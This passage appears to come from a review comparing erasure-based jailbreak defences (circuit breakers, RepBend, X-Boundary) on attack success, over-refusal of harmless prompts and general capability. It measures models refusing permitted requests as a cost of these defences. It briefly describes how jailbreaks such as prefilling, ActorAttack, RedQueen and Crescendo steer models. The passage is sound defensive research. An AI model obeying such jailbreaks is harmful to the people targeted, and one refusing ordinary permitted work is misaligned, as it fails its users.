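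Nearly all of this came from conversation length. The program stopped an attack once it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because the path also gets longer with every turn. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them all to six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. This selection may account for part of the fall, since it also lowered the share of successful attacks from 69.6% to 21.9%.

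Similar shortcuts may affect the activation studies. Jailbreak templates are often much longer than the plain requests compared with them. GPT-4 wrote the safe prompts in JailbreakLens but not the harmful ones. X-Boundary's boundary-safe and harmful training answers came from different models. If the plotted answers did too, part of the gap may come from differences in writing style. A fairer test would match the examples for length and source, train a probe on some harmful and boundary-safe prompts, and score it on prompts from a different collection.

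A detector with a high AUROC can also make many errors when one group is small. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu built a detector to distinguish harmful answers from refusals, using activations averaged over the first eight tokens of each reply from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At layer 9 it reached an AUROC of 0.960 on a test set of 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals. The reported accuracy of 88.3% and F1 score of 0.481 imply that it caught 13 of the harmful answers but also flagged 27 refusals. Labelling every reply a refusal would have given an accuracy of 94%. Xu had also dropped all refusals of harmless prompts from the data, which removed the cases nearest the boundary.

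## Controlled training experiments: fewer jailbreaks against more refusals of harmless prompts

To learn how much erasure reduces a model's usefulness, which measurements of activations can't show, developers train the method into a model and compare it with the untreated version on harmful and harmless prompts. Circuit breakers, RepBend and X-Boundary were each tested this way by their own developers, on models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, and all three greatly reduced attack success. The number of harmless requests that the models stopped answering varied much more and depended heavily on the training data.

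### Circuit breakers against nine attacks

Zou and colleagues sent HarmBench requests to two models, first directly and then using nine kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced harmful content.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, untreated | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, untreated | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
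| Handwritten jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer (reused prompts from a tree search) | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG (an optimised string of characters) | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Translation into six languages | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the answer) | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
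| Optimised input vectors | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Steering the activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

On Llama-3, two thirds of the untreated model's average attack success rate comes from the last three attacks, which need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Over the other seven rows, the average falls from 17.8% to 2.4%. Prefilling is the most direct test of the idea behind erasure, because it skips the refusal and starts the model partway through a harmful answer. Its success rate falls from 84.9% to 3.3%.

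The training data contained none of these attacks, although Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. They also tested R2D2, a Mistral model that other researchers had trained specifically against GCG. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against circuit breakers, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time and TAP-Transfer 68.7%. This supports the argument for targeting the harmful state instead of a particular attack. PAIR remained the most successful attack on the Mistral model with circuit breakers.

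Circuit breakers also reduced compliance with harmful requests in tests with images and software agents. On 133 harmful text-image pairs, an attack that subtly altered the pixels succeeded 91.0% of the time against an untreated vision-language model and 14.3% with circuit breakers. An instruction to refuse unsafe questions cut compliance to 12.0% when the images were unaltered, but gave no protection against altered ones (96.2%). In the agent test, Llama-3 received 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone about a fake lottery win. When the researchers forced it to begin its response with a function call, circuit breakers cut compliance from 82% to 14%. The harmful training requests and the harmless examples in the retain set used function definitions from the same collection, so the model could not tell them apart by function names alone.

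Zou and colleagues split the harmful data in the erase set into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, protected the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral's results depended less on whether the training and test categories matched. The Llama results support the suggestion from Zhao and colleagues' measurements that an erase set needs examples from each category.

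These experiments provide little evidence about harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal only on ordinary WildChat requests, where it rose on both models. Their retain set already contained XSTest, so it could not serve as an independent test.

### RepBend and the choice of training data

Yousefpour and colleagues compared RepBend with two versions of circuit breakers: the released models and models they trained with the same method on their own data. They also compared it with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make harmful answers less probable without using activations. Attack success is an average over eight tests, and the harmless requests come from WildJailbreak.

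| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untreated | 34.0% | 92.0% |
| Released circuit breakers | 8.0% | 52.4% |
| Retrained circuit breakers | 8.6% | 89.2% |
| NPO | 10.6% | 43.2% |
| RepBend | 3.1% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-7B, untreated | 60.6% | 100.0% |
| Released circuit breakers | 11.7% | 82.0% |
| Retrained circuit breakers | 19.2% | 97.6% |
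| NPO | 5.8% | 70.0% |
| RepBend | 3.2% | 93.6% |

RepBend stopped the most attacks on both models. On Llama-3, most of its advantage over retrained circuit breakers came from attacks with access to the model's internals, which succeeded on average 3.3% of the time with RepBend and 18.0% with circuit breakers. For the subset using optimised input vectors, the rates were 3.3% and 41.7%.

On Llama-3, retraining circuit breakers on different data raised the share of harmless requests answered from 52.4% to 89.2%, while attack success barely changed. The same erase loss therefore led to heavy over-refusal with one dataset but very little with another. However, the new data included harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so both RepBend and the retrained circuit breakers were trained on prompts like those in the test.

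Their other over-refusal test, XSTest, is hard to interpret because the scores appear to include the unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse. Nearly all the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 450, the size of the full collection. RepBend and the untreated models scored within about a point of each other on this test.

RepBend caused more refusals of harmless requests in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model that the researchers tuned less. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 82.8%, while its compliance with plain HarmBench requests fell from 11.6% to 6.6%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered 99.6% of the harmless requests.

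### X-Boundary beside four other methods

The X-Boundary experiments provide the most direct comparison of attacks stopped and harmless prompts refused. Lu and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, gradient ascent, circuit breakers and X-Boundary. They repeated all but gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-14B. They trained new circuit-breaker models on the original harmful data plus answers they had extracted with multi-turn attacks.

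They tested each model against three multi-turn attacks. ActorAttack approaches the harmful request through related people, organisations or things, as in the conversation about the environmental regulator and mercury. RedQueen disguises the request as an attempt to prevent harm. In one example, a priest says a penitent has confessed to planning forgery, and asks for a fictional version of the plan so that he can judge it. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates, adapting each message to the model's last reply.

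Each cell in the table below gives the average success rate of the three attacks, then the average over-refusal rate on XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest, both as percentages.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 / 9.4 | 59.2 / 8.2 | 53.2 / 12.1 | 57.0 / 4.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3 / 37.2 | 15.0 / 46.7 | 25.8 / 45.9 | 26.0 / 47.2 |
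| Preference optimisation | 12.2 / 26.7 | 24.7 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 30.5 | 43.8 / 7.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.3 / 18.6 | 23.7 / 70.4 | 14.3 / 49.0 | – |
| Circuit breakers | 9.0 / 34.8 | 11.0 / 31.1 | 12.8 / 45.6 | 12.0 / 47.8 |
| X-Boundary | 9.2 / 14.8 | 13.7 / 11.9 | 14.5 / 19.8 | 14.0 / 7.8 |

Llama-3-8B allows the cleanest comparison because circuit breakers and X-Boundary both cut ActorAttack's success rate from 58.5% to 16.5%. Circuit breakers raised over-refusal by 25.4 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for X-Boundary. Of roughly 1,150 harmless prompts, the untreated model refused about 109, the circuit-breaker model 406, and the X-Boundary model 173.

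The abstract of the X-Boundary paper reports a reduction in over-refusal of "about 20%". This is a drop of 20 percentage points, from 34.8% with circuit breakers to 14.8% with X-Boundary. Over-refusal was still higher with X-Boundary than in the untreated model.

The rise was very uneven across the four tests:

| Over-refusal on Llama-3-8B | Untreated | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
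| XSTest | 6.80% | 23.60% | 8.40% |
| OKTest | 9.00% | 27.67% | 14.00% |
| OR-Bench | 8.00% | 36.00% | 8.00% |
| PHTest | 13.67% | 52.00% | 28.67% |

X-Boundary did not increase refusals on OR-Bench, which supplied its boundary-safe training prompts. On PHTest, refusals more than doubled, from about one prompt in seven to one in every three or four. PHTest refusals also at least doubled on Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.6% to 15.0%, and on Mistral-7B, from 13.0% to 26.3%. X-Boundary therefore separated harmful prompts from harmless ones much better than circuit breakers did, but the separation was far from exact on prompts from a different source.

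X-Boundary also appears to protect slightly less well against jailbreaks than circuit breakers. Across four models and three attacks, its attack success rate was higher in ten comparisons, by between half a percentage point and four points, and tied in the other two. Each difference is too small to be conclusive alone, but none of them favoured X-Boundary.

### Which parts of X-Boundary do the work

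Lu and colleagues also added the components of X-Boundary one at a time. Each cell below shows, in order, the ActorAttack success rate, the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench, and the average over-refusal rate on the other three tests, all in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 / 8.0 / 9.8 | 76.0 / 1.7 / 10.3 | 70.0 / 4.3 / 14.7 |
| Single-turn harmful data | 36.5 / 14.3 / 18.0 | 63.0 / 6.7 / 14.3 | 46.0 / 18.0 / 26.6 |
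| Multi-turn harmful data added | 16.5 / 36.0 / 34.4 | 15.5 / 34.0 / 30.0 | 15.0 / 55.0 / 42.5 |
| Boundary-safe data added | 15.0 / 11.7 / 22.4 | 15.5 / 6.3 / 23.8 | 13.5 / 12.7 / 33.3 |
| Separation loss added | 16.5 / 8.0 / 17.0 | 17.5 / 5.3 / 14.0 | 16.0 / 10.3 / 23.0 |

#### Multi-turn data

Most of the protection against ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B came from the multi-turn data, which cut the attack's success rate from 63.0% to 15.5%. The same data also caused most of the over-refusal, with refusals on that model rising by about 27 percentage points on OR-Bench and 29 on PHTest.

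One likely reason is that answers extracted through an innocent-looking conversation read more like ordinary educational text than the blunt answers in the circuit-breaker data do, so erasing their representations would disturb more of the activations that legitimate answers rely on. Lu and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the original circuit-breaker data caused so much less over-refusal in the same experiment.

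#### Boundary-safe data

Adding boundary-safe answers to the retain set nearly removed the excess refusals on OR-Bench, but the effect varied on other tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 43.7% to 25.0% on PHTest but only from 20.4% to 18.0% on XSTest, and they rose from 26.0% to 28.3% on OKTest. Lu and colleagues suggest that machine-written training prompts help most on machine-written tests, such as OR-Bench and PHTest. On Llama-3-8B, however, refusals also fell by nearly 10 points on both XSTest and OKTest, which are handwritten, so the benefit can extend beyond machine-written tests.

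Adding more boundary-safe examples can make attacks succeed more often again. Lu and colleagues varied the number of these examples without the separation loss and found that, with 500, training hardly reduced attack success. The retain loss held so much of the sensitive region in place that the erase loss could no longer move the harmful activations within it. The effect must differ between models, because Lu and colleagues chose 500 examples for Llama-3-8B, where ActorAttack success was only 15.0% without the separation loss. On Mistral-7B, adding boundary-safe data raised the success of a different attack, RedQueen, from 11.5% to 30.0%.

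#### The separation loss

On Qwen2.5-7B, the separation loss cut refusals of harmless prompts by a further 7.6 points on XSTest, 11.7 on OKTest and 10.0 on PHTest. The average cut across the three tests was 9.75 points, compared with 5.4 on Llama-3-8B and 10.4 on Mistral-7B. The loss also brought the RedQueen attack success rate on Mistral-7B back down to 13.5%. These gains on tests from outside the training collection are the best evidence that the loss has a benefit that extra data alone doesn't provide.

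The ablation doesn't show whether the loss makes the model better at recognising harm or only separates refusing from answering. The loss mainly reduced refusals, while attack success stayed level or rose slightly, which fits either explanation. Testing a version that pushes harmful answers directly away from boundary-safe ones would help distinguish the two, but Lu and colleagues did not do this.

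A wider gap between harmful and safe activations isn't always better. *DeepSight* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing and diagnosing models, links very large separation in Gemma-3-27B-IT (a distance of 2,998.57 between the average safe and harmful activations) to poorer judgement on prompts near the boundary between safe and harmful. This is weak evidence that a wide gap worsens judgement, because the link is a correlation and raw distances depend on the magnitude of a model's activations. But it is a reason to judge a separation method by the model's answers instead of the size of the gap.

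### Reasoning models

Circuit breakers did much worse on two reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table gives attack success rates, and the HarmBench column covers plain harmful requests.

| Model and training | HarmBench | ActorAttack | RedQueen |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untreated | 55.42% | 83.50% | 58.50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.25% | 44.50% | 28.50% |
| Circuit breakers | 52.80% | 77.50% | 55.00% |
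| X-Boundary | 13.33% | 34.00% | 27.00% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untreated | 60.42% | 79.00% | 60.50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.33% | 59.50% | 42.50% |
| Circuit breakers | 57.92% | 54.00% | 55.50% |
| X-Boundary | 20.80% | 43.50% | 36.00% |

On the Llama version, supervised fine-tuning stopped nearly as many attacks as X-Boundary, but it raised the average over-refusal rate to 47.7%. With X-Boundary, more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks still worked on both models, which is weaker protection than it gave the chat models.

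The failure of circuit breakers is puzzling, because X-Boundary uses the same erase loss. On the chat models, X-Boundary's additional components reduced over-refusal but never made it resist attacks better than circuit breakers. Here, they apparently increased erasure from almost none to a great deal. Apart from the false proposition about convergence, Lu and colleagues' only explanation is that reasoning models may arrange their activations differently.

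The circuit-breaker runs may simply have needed different settings. Lu and colleagues list training settings for the four chat models but not for the reasoning models. Trying several loss weights and training lengths would show whether the method or the tuning failed.

The over-refusal rates for X-Boundary are identical for the two reasoning models on all four tests, at 2.40%, 3.00%, 7.33% and 12.00%. Two different models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so at least one row is probably a copying error. On Qwen2.5-14B, supervised fine-tuning and circuit breakers also have the same rates on XSTest (43.60%) and OKTest (51.33%), which could be another error.

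### Sampling error

The reported rates for ActorAttack and RedQueen move in steps of half a point, which implies about 200 scored items each, although Lu and colleagues describe 600 test conversations for each attack. The rates for Crescendo move in steps of two points, which implies 50. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A rate of 16.5% on 200 items has a margin of error of 5.1 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 22%. The 10% Crescendo rate on Llama-3-8B represents five successes, and the true rate could be between about 4% and 21%. On the chat models, no single difference in attack success between circuit breakers and X-Boundary is large enough to distinguish from this noise.

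The main over-refusal results are much more reliable. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and the steps between reported rates imply that the other tests have about 300 each. On Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary's refusal rate on PHTest is 23 percentage points (±8) lower than that of circuit breakers and 15 points (±6) higher than that of the untreated model. On XSTest, X-Boundary refuses four more prompts than the untreated model, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

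These margins are calculated as if the compared models' results were independent, but both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could detect smaller differences. The margins also include only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. Lu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### How the design favours each method

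Several choices probably made X-Boundary look better than it would on unfamiliar prompts. Even with overlapping questions removed, the OR-Bench training and test prompts are likely to share style and subject matter, so the OR-Bench results measure success on familiar kinds of prompt. X-Boundary still has a substantial advantage over circuit breakers when OR-Bench is excluded. Averaged over the other three tests, its over-refusal rate on Llama-3-8B is 17.0%, compared with 34.4% for circuit breakers and 9.8% for the untreated model.

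X-Boundary also benefited from the search for the best number of boundary-safe examples for each model, while the circuit-breaker runs had no comparable adjustment to reduce over-refusal. A developer using X-Boundary on a new model would need to repeat this search.

The circuit-breaker models refused 23.6% of the safe XSTest prompts on Llama-3-8B and 45.2% on Mistral-7B, although XSTest should have favoured them. The original retain set included XSTest prompts, and Lu and colleagues say that they left the remaining data settings unchanged. If those prompts were in the retain set, training on them did not prevent these refusals once the multi-turn data were added.

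The headline attack, ActorAttack, also resembles the training data because it generated the conversations in SafeMTData, which supplied the multi-turn harmful answers. RedQueen and Crescendo are better tests of whether protection transfers to another kind of conversation. Both became much less successful, though they started from lower success rates than ActorAttack on every chat model.

The HarmBench classifier selected the harmful multi-turn answers for training and then scored the answers to ActorAttack and RedQueen. If it systematically misses some kind of harmful answer, those answers would be missing from the erase set and would also count as safe in the test. Results were similar on Crescendo, which GPT-4o scored, so there is no sign that this problem is large, but ruling it out would take human judges.

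#### Damage that refusal counts miss

Counting refusals can also hide damage to harmless answers. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained models with several erasure methods and measured how often they answered harmless OR-Bench prompts with gibberish. Circuit breakers led to gibberish in 77% of answers on Llama-3-8B and 22.1% on Mistral-7B, and the triplet loss in 33.6% on Mistral-7B. The paper's own method, which pushes a model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model, produced none.

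The 77% figure shouldn't be applied to the original circuit breakers, because Wertheizer and colleagues used different training data and applied the loss at layers 18 to 30, whereas Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20. But the result shows that a model can have an acceptable refusal rate on sensitive subjects and still be useless on those subjects. Lu and colleagues don't say how they counted gibberish in their over-refusal tests, so some harmless prompts in their tables may have received neither a refusal nor a usable answer.

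### X-Boundary as a baseline in 2026

Other groups have since used X-Boundary as a comparison, with conflicting results. *MultiBreak* (2026), which introduces a large collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that X-Boundary cut the jailbreaks' first-attempt success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. This is close to what Lu and colleagues found with ActorAttack on Llama-3-8B.

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that X-Boundary gave much weaker protection on the same model. ActorAttack succeeded 57.25% of the time and Crescendo 63.97%. The refusal rate on XSTest was 12.84%, compared with 5.48% for the untreated model. That is an increase of 7.4 points, compared with the 1.6 points Lu and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B. TRACE trains the model's output token by token and uses only single-turn examples. It had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of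 model and attack that its developers tested. Like Lu and colleagues, they were comparing their own method with baselines they had less reason to tune.

Part of the disagreement might come from how persistent the attacker was in each test. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested other kinds of defence and found that they looked about three times as protective against a fixed set of prompts as against an attacker allowed ten attempts. MultiBreak's figure counts only the first attempt. The ActorAttack and RedQueen tests in the X-Boundary paper used conversations prepared in advance, so an attacker who revised the questions after each refusal might succeed more often.

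Circuit breakers trained only on single-turn data have also given partial protection in conversations. In *D-Judge* (2026), they cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6% to 17.0%. D-Judge rewrites the model's replies to mislead the automatic judge that an attacker uses to refine the next message. Adding it to circuit breakers lowered the average to 3.0%. A defender may therefore be able to use milder erasure, with less over-refusal, by combining it with a defence outside the model. *D-Judge* did not test that trade-off for X-Boundary.

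## Tests of general capability

Erasure usually changes a model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and coding by no more than a point or two. The main exception is a RepBend model that lost about a third of its arithmetic score when another group tested it. These tests contain few questions close to harmful subjects, where erasure is most likely to do damage.

### Circuit breakers and X-Boundary

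Zou and colleagues measured general capability with MT-Bench, a set of short conversations that another language model scores out of 10, and the Open LLM average, which combines six tests, most of them multiple-choice. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.05 to 8.00 and the Open LLM average from 68.8 to 68.3. On Mistral-7B, MT-Bench went from 7.60 to 7.53 and the average stayed at 65.4.

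They describe the cost as less than 1%, which is true of the averages but not of every test. HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 78.6 to 76.8 on Llama and from 84.8 to 82.6 on Mistral. Gains on other tests offset this on Mistral, where GSM8K rose from 42.9 to 44.1. The size of the HellaSwag drop may depend on the scoring. Simko and colleagues tested the same released models with a set-up that gave lower HellaSwag scores overall, and found drops of only 0.3 and 0.4 points.

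Mistral models with other defences scored lower. RMU's random-target loss lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for the cosine loss in the same experiment. R2D2, the model trained against GCG attacks, scored 6.00 on MT-Bench and 61.2 on the Open LLM average. However, R2D2 had received only supervised fine-tuning before its adversarial training, so part of the gap may come from a weaker starting model.

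Circuit breakers also did little harm to models that process images or call software functions. The score on MMMU, which tests question answering about images, went from 34.7 to 34.2, and the score on LLaVA-Wild, which tests conversation about images, went from 79.2 to 79.3. An instruction to refuse unsafe questions lowered the LLaVA-Wild score to 75.9. On a function-calling test, Llama-3 scored 74.8 on its own, 76.0 with circuit breakers and 72.0 with a safety instruction. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that scored higher than the original on both overall measures (8.21 and 71.9), but it combines circuit breakers with other methods, so its gains can't be attributed to erasure.

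Lu and colleagues measured knowledge, arithmetic and coding separately. Each cell gives the MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval scores, in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 / 79.1 / 59.2 | 74.3 / 80.7 / 81.7 | 60.0 / 45.3 / 34.8 | 80.1 / 82.5 / 79.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 / 76.2 / 54.3 | 74.3 / 76.4 / 77.4 | 58.9 / 41.6 / 27.4 | 79.6 / 82.2 / 81.7 |
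| Circuit breakers | 67.7 / 78.5 / 59.8 | 74.2 / 80.4 / 81.1 | 59.9 / 46.6 / 33.5 | 79.6 / 82.6 / 82.9 |
| X-Boundary | 67.9 / 78.7 / 59.8 | 74.2 / 80.5 / 81.1 | 59.8 / 45.3 / 36.6 | 79.5 / 82.2 / 81.1 |

The changes under X-Boundary are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the Llama model got about five more wrong than before. HumanEval has 164, so Mistral's gain of 1.8 points means it solved three more. Supervised fine-tuning substantially damaged the three smaller models, and Mistral lost about a fifth of its coding score.

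However, a model can score well on these tests and still refuse many harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Circuit breakers and X-Boundary score within 0.3 points of each other on MMLU for every model, although circuit breakers made Llama-3-8B refuse more than twice as many of these prompts as X-Boundary did. Gradient ascent made Qwen2.5-7B refuse about 70% of them, yet the model's MMLU score rose slightly, to 74.6.

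### A RepBend model that stopped doing arithmetic

Simko and colleagues ran the same tests on the released Llama-3-8B models for circuit breakers and RepBend and on their own triplet-loss models. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and has two multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the true answer the highest probability, and MC2 measures the total probability it gives to true answers. In the last two columns, the model has to write its answer.

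| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 81.6 | 57.8 | 63.7 | 36.2 | 51.7 | 75.4 | 46.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 81.4 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 37.0 | 51.6 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| RepBend | 81.0 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 41.0 | 60.1 | 49.1 | 2.1 |
| Triplet loss | 81.3 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 40.8 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 82.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 43.0 | 57.3 | 74.9 | 44.6 |

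After RepBend, the model solved 347 fewer GSM8K problems, and its score for written TruthfulQA answers fell almost to zero. Its five multiple-choice scores rose by 2.4 points on average, so judging by those scores alone, RepBend would seem to have improved the model.

Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage because the model never writes anything. The testing program computes the probability of each answer on offer and picks the highest:

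$$\hat k=\arg\max_k\,\log p(\text{answer}_k\mid\text{question})$$

The model can be close to breaking down and still rank four answers correctly. When it writes, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one bad token can ruin the rest. If the chance of breaking down is $\varepsilon$ at every token, the chance of completing an answer of $n$ tokens without a breakdown is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With answers of 100 tokens, an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.43% would lower a score of 75.4% to 49.1%. On a test that uses a single token, the score would fall by less than half a point. Real breakdowns are unlikely to be this regular.

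The broken answers suggest that ordinary arithmetic could trigger the state that training seems to have prepared for harmful answers. On a problem about how many animals a hunter had killed over two days, the model began to work out the answer, then produced strings of syllables. It did the same on the problem about ants and bugs, which mentions no violence. The fragment "illet" repeats in that answer and also appears in the RepBend model's replies to requests about making hydrogen cyanide and sarin, which Yousefpour and colleagues print as examples of successful defence. They had found garbled text in only 3 of 320 responses to HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B, so this failure could not be predicted from the amount of gibberish on harmful prompts.

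#### RepBend's own figures

Yousefpour and colleagues reported much smaller losses on the same base model. BBH tests difficult reasoning, and Codex tests programming. The circuit-breaker row shows results for their retrained version. Task arithmetic trains one copy of the model on safe text and another on unsafe text, then subtracts part of the second copy's weights from the first's.

| Training | MT-Bench | MMLU | BBH | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Codex |
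|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.84 | 65.9 | 62.3 | 60.8 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| RepBend | 7.71 | 64.9 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 73.0 | 52.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.74 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 76.0 | 51.7 |
| RMU | 4.01 | 58.2 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 7.00 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 3.0 | 47.7 |

The multiple-choice format can't explain why the two groups disagree about RepBend, because GSM8K and MT-Bench both require written answers. One group's TruthfulQA score may also be based on written answers, since the group lists two models for judging them among the models it used. Sampling error is too small to explain the disagreement. The same group's GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which implies 200 problems and a margin of error of about 6 points, but the two RepBend scores are 24 points apart.

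The groups used different testing programs, lm-eval and safety-eval. These may present the questions differently, for instance with or without the formatting that marks a user's turn, and a retrained model might perform well with one format but not the other. The released weights may also differ from those behind the published table. Running the same weights through both programs would help narrow down the cause. Until then, Yousefpour and colleagues' claim of negligible loss holds for their set-up, but the released Llama model is unreliable in at least one other set-up.

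The damage doesn't seem inevitable with RepBend's approach. In Simko and colleagues' tests, its Mistral version scored 42.2 on GSM8K, compared with 41.8 for the untreated model, and lost only 3.9 points on written TruthfulQA. They also trained a Llama model with a similar combination of loss terms, but added a margin to limit how far the harmful activations moved away. That model still scored 73.8 on GSM8K and 45.3 on written TruthfulQA, even though it trained for more than twice as many steps as RepBend. The lack of a limit in RepBend is a plausible cause of the damage, although Simko and colleagues' model also had a heavier penalty for changing its predictions on safe text.

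Task arithmetic improved MMLU and BBH scores but wiped out the GSM8K score, while RMU halved the MT-Bench score and barely changed the GSM8K score. Even two tests that both require writing, such as GSM8K and MT-Bench, can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model still works.

### Reasoning models

Faults that build up over a long answer should affect reasoning models most. Lu and colleagues tested two such models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each cell gives the score in per cent and the average output length in tokens.

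| Model and training | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untreated | 50.0 / 15,672 | 50.0 / 8,911 | 40.0 / 6,457 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 / 13,679 | 45.0 / 8,700 | 35.1 / 6,804 |
| Circuit breakers | 46.7 / 15,488 | 47.0 / 9,089 | 40.7 / 6,480 |
| X-Boundary | 50.0 / 13,311 | 50.0 / 8,233 | 39.9 / 6,498 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untreated | 53.3 / 11,047 | 49.0 / 8,593 | 39.8 / 6,683 |
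| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.7 / 13,845 | 49.0 / 8,176 | 36.4 / 6,825 |
| Circuit breakers | 46.7 / 12,610 | 47.0 / 8,356 | 39.3 / 6,537 |
| X-Boundary | 53.3 / 12,960 | 50.5 / 8,238 | 40.0 / 6,583 |

The X-Boundary preprint reports some of these scores twice, with different values. In the table that includes lengths, the AIME and GPQA scores for supervised fine-tuning on the Llama model are swapped. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a score from one attempt at each must be a multiple of 3.33. This fits 40.00 but not 44.95, so the scores above follow the version that gives 40.00 for AIME.

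Lu and colleagues write that X-Boundary leads to shorter outputs and that this might indirectly affect reasoning. Their figures only partly support the claim about length. Outputs became shorter in four of the six comparisons, but by more than 5% in only two, both on the Llama model. That model's AIME answers became 15% shorter, while the Qwen model's became 17% longer. Every defence they tried lengthened the Qwen model's AIME answers, supervised fine-tuning most of all. With only 30 AIME problems, a few very long solutions can shift the average considerably. There is therefore no good evidence of a general effect on length.

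X-Boundary largely preserved accuracy. If its Llama version broke down even once every 10,000 tokens on average, about three quarters of answers as long as its AIME solutions would contain a breakdown. The unchanged score suggests that breakdowns on mathematics are much rarer. Still, a score of 50% on 30 problems has a margin of error of 18 points, and circuit breakers reduced the number of AIME problems solved by one on one model and two on the other. The circuit-breaker scores for the Llama version also provide little evidence about how much erasure harms capability, because that training had hardly reduced the model's harmful answers.

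### Knowledge next to the erased subject

None of these benchmarks focuses on the subjects where harmless and harmful questions have similar activations. An arithmetic problem about spending at an arcade, or a program that sorts a list, is very different from anything in the erase set. The retain set also consists largely of ordinary conversation, so training directly protects the kind of ability the benchmarks measure.

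An average score can hide damage to individual subjects, as it did in the 2024 results for CUT, an earlier version of RMU that steered the model towards acting like a novice. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model, CUT lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, even though CUT damaged performance on its virology and computer security questions.

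Such losses barely lower the overall MMLU score because the benchmark covers 57 subjects. Of its roughly 14,000 test questions, 166 are about virology and 100 about computer security. If accuracy on both fell from 60% to 25%, the overall score would drop by 0.7 points, or by 1.2 if each subject counted equally. The MMLU score of a larger model, Yi-34B, fell by 3.9 points. Those two subjects could not account for that even if the model had gone from perfect scores to guessing, so accuracy must have fallen in other subjects too.

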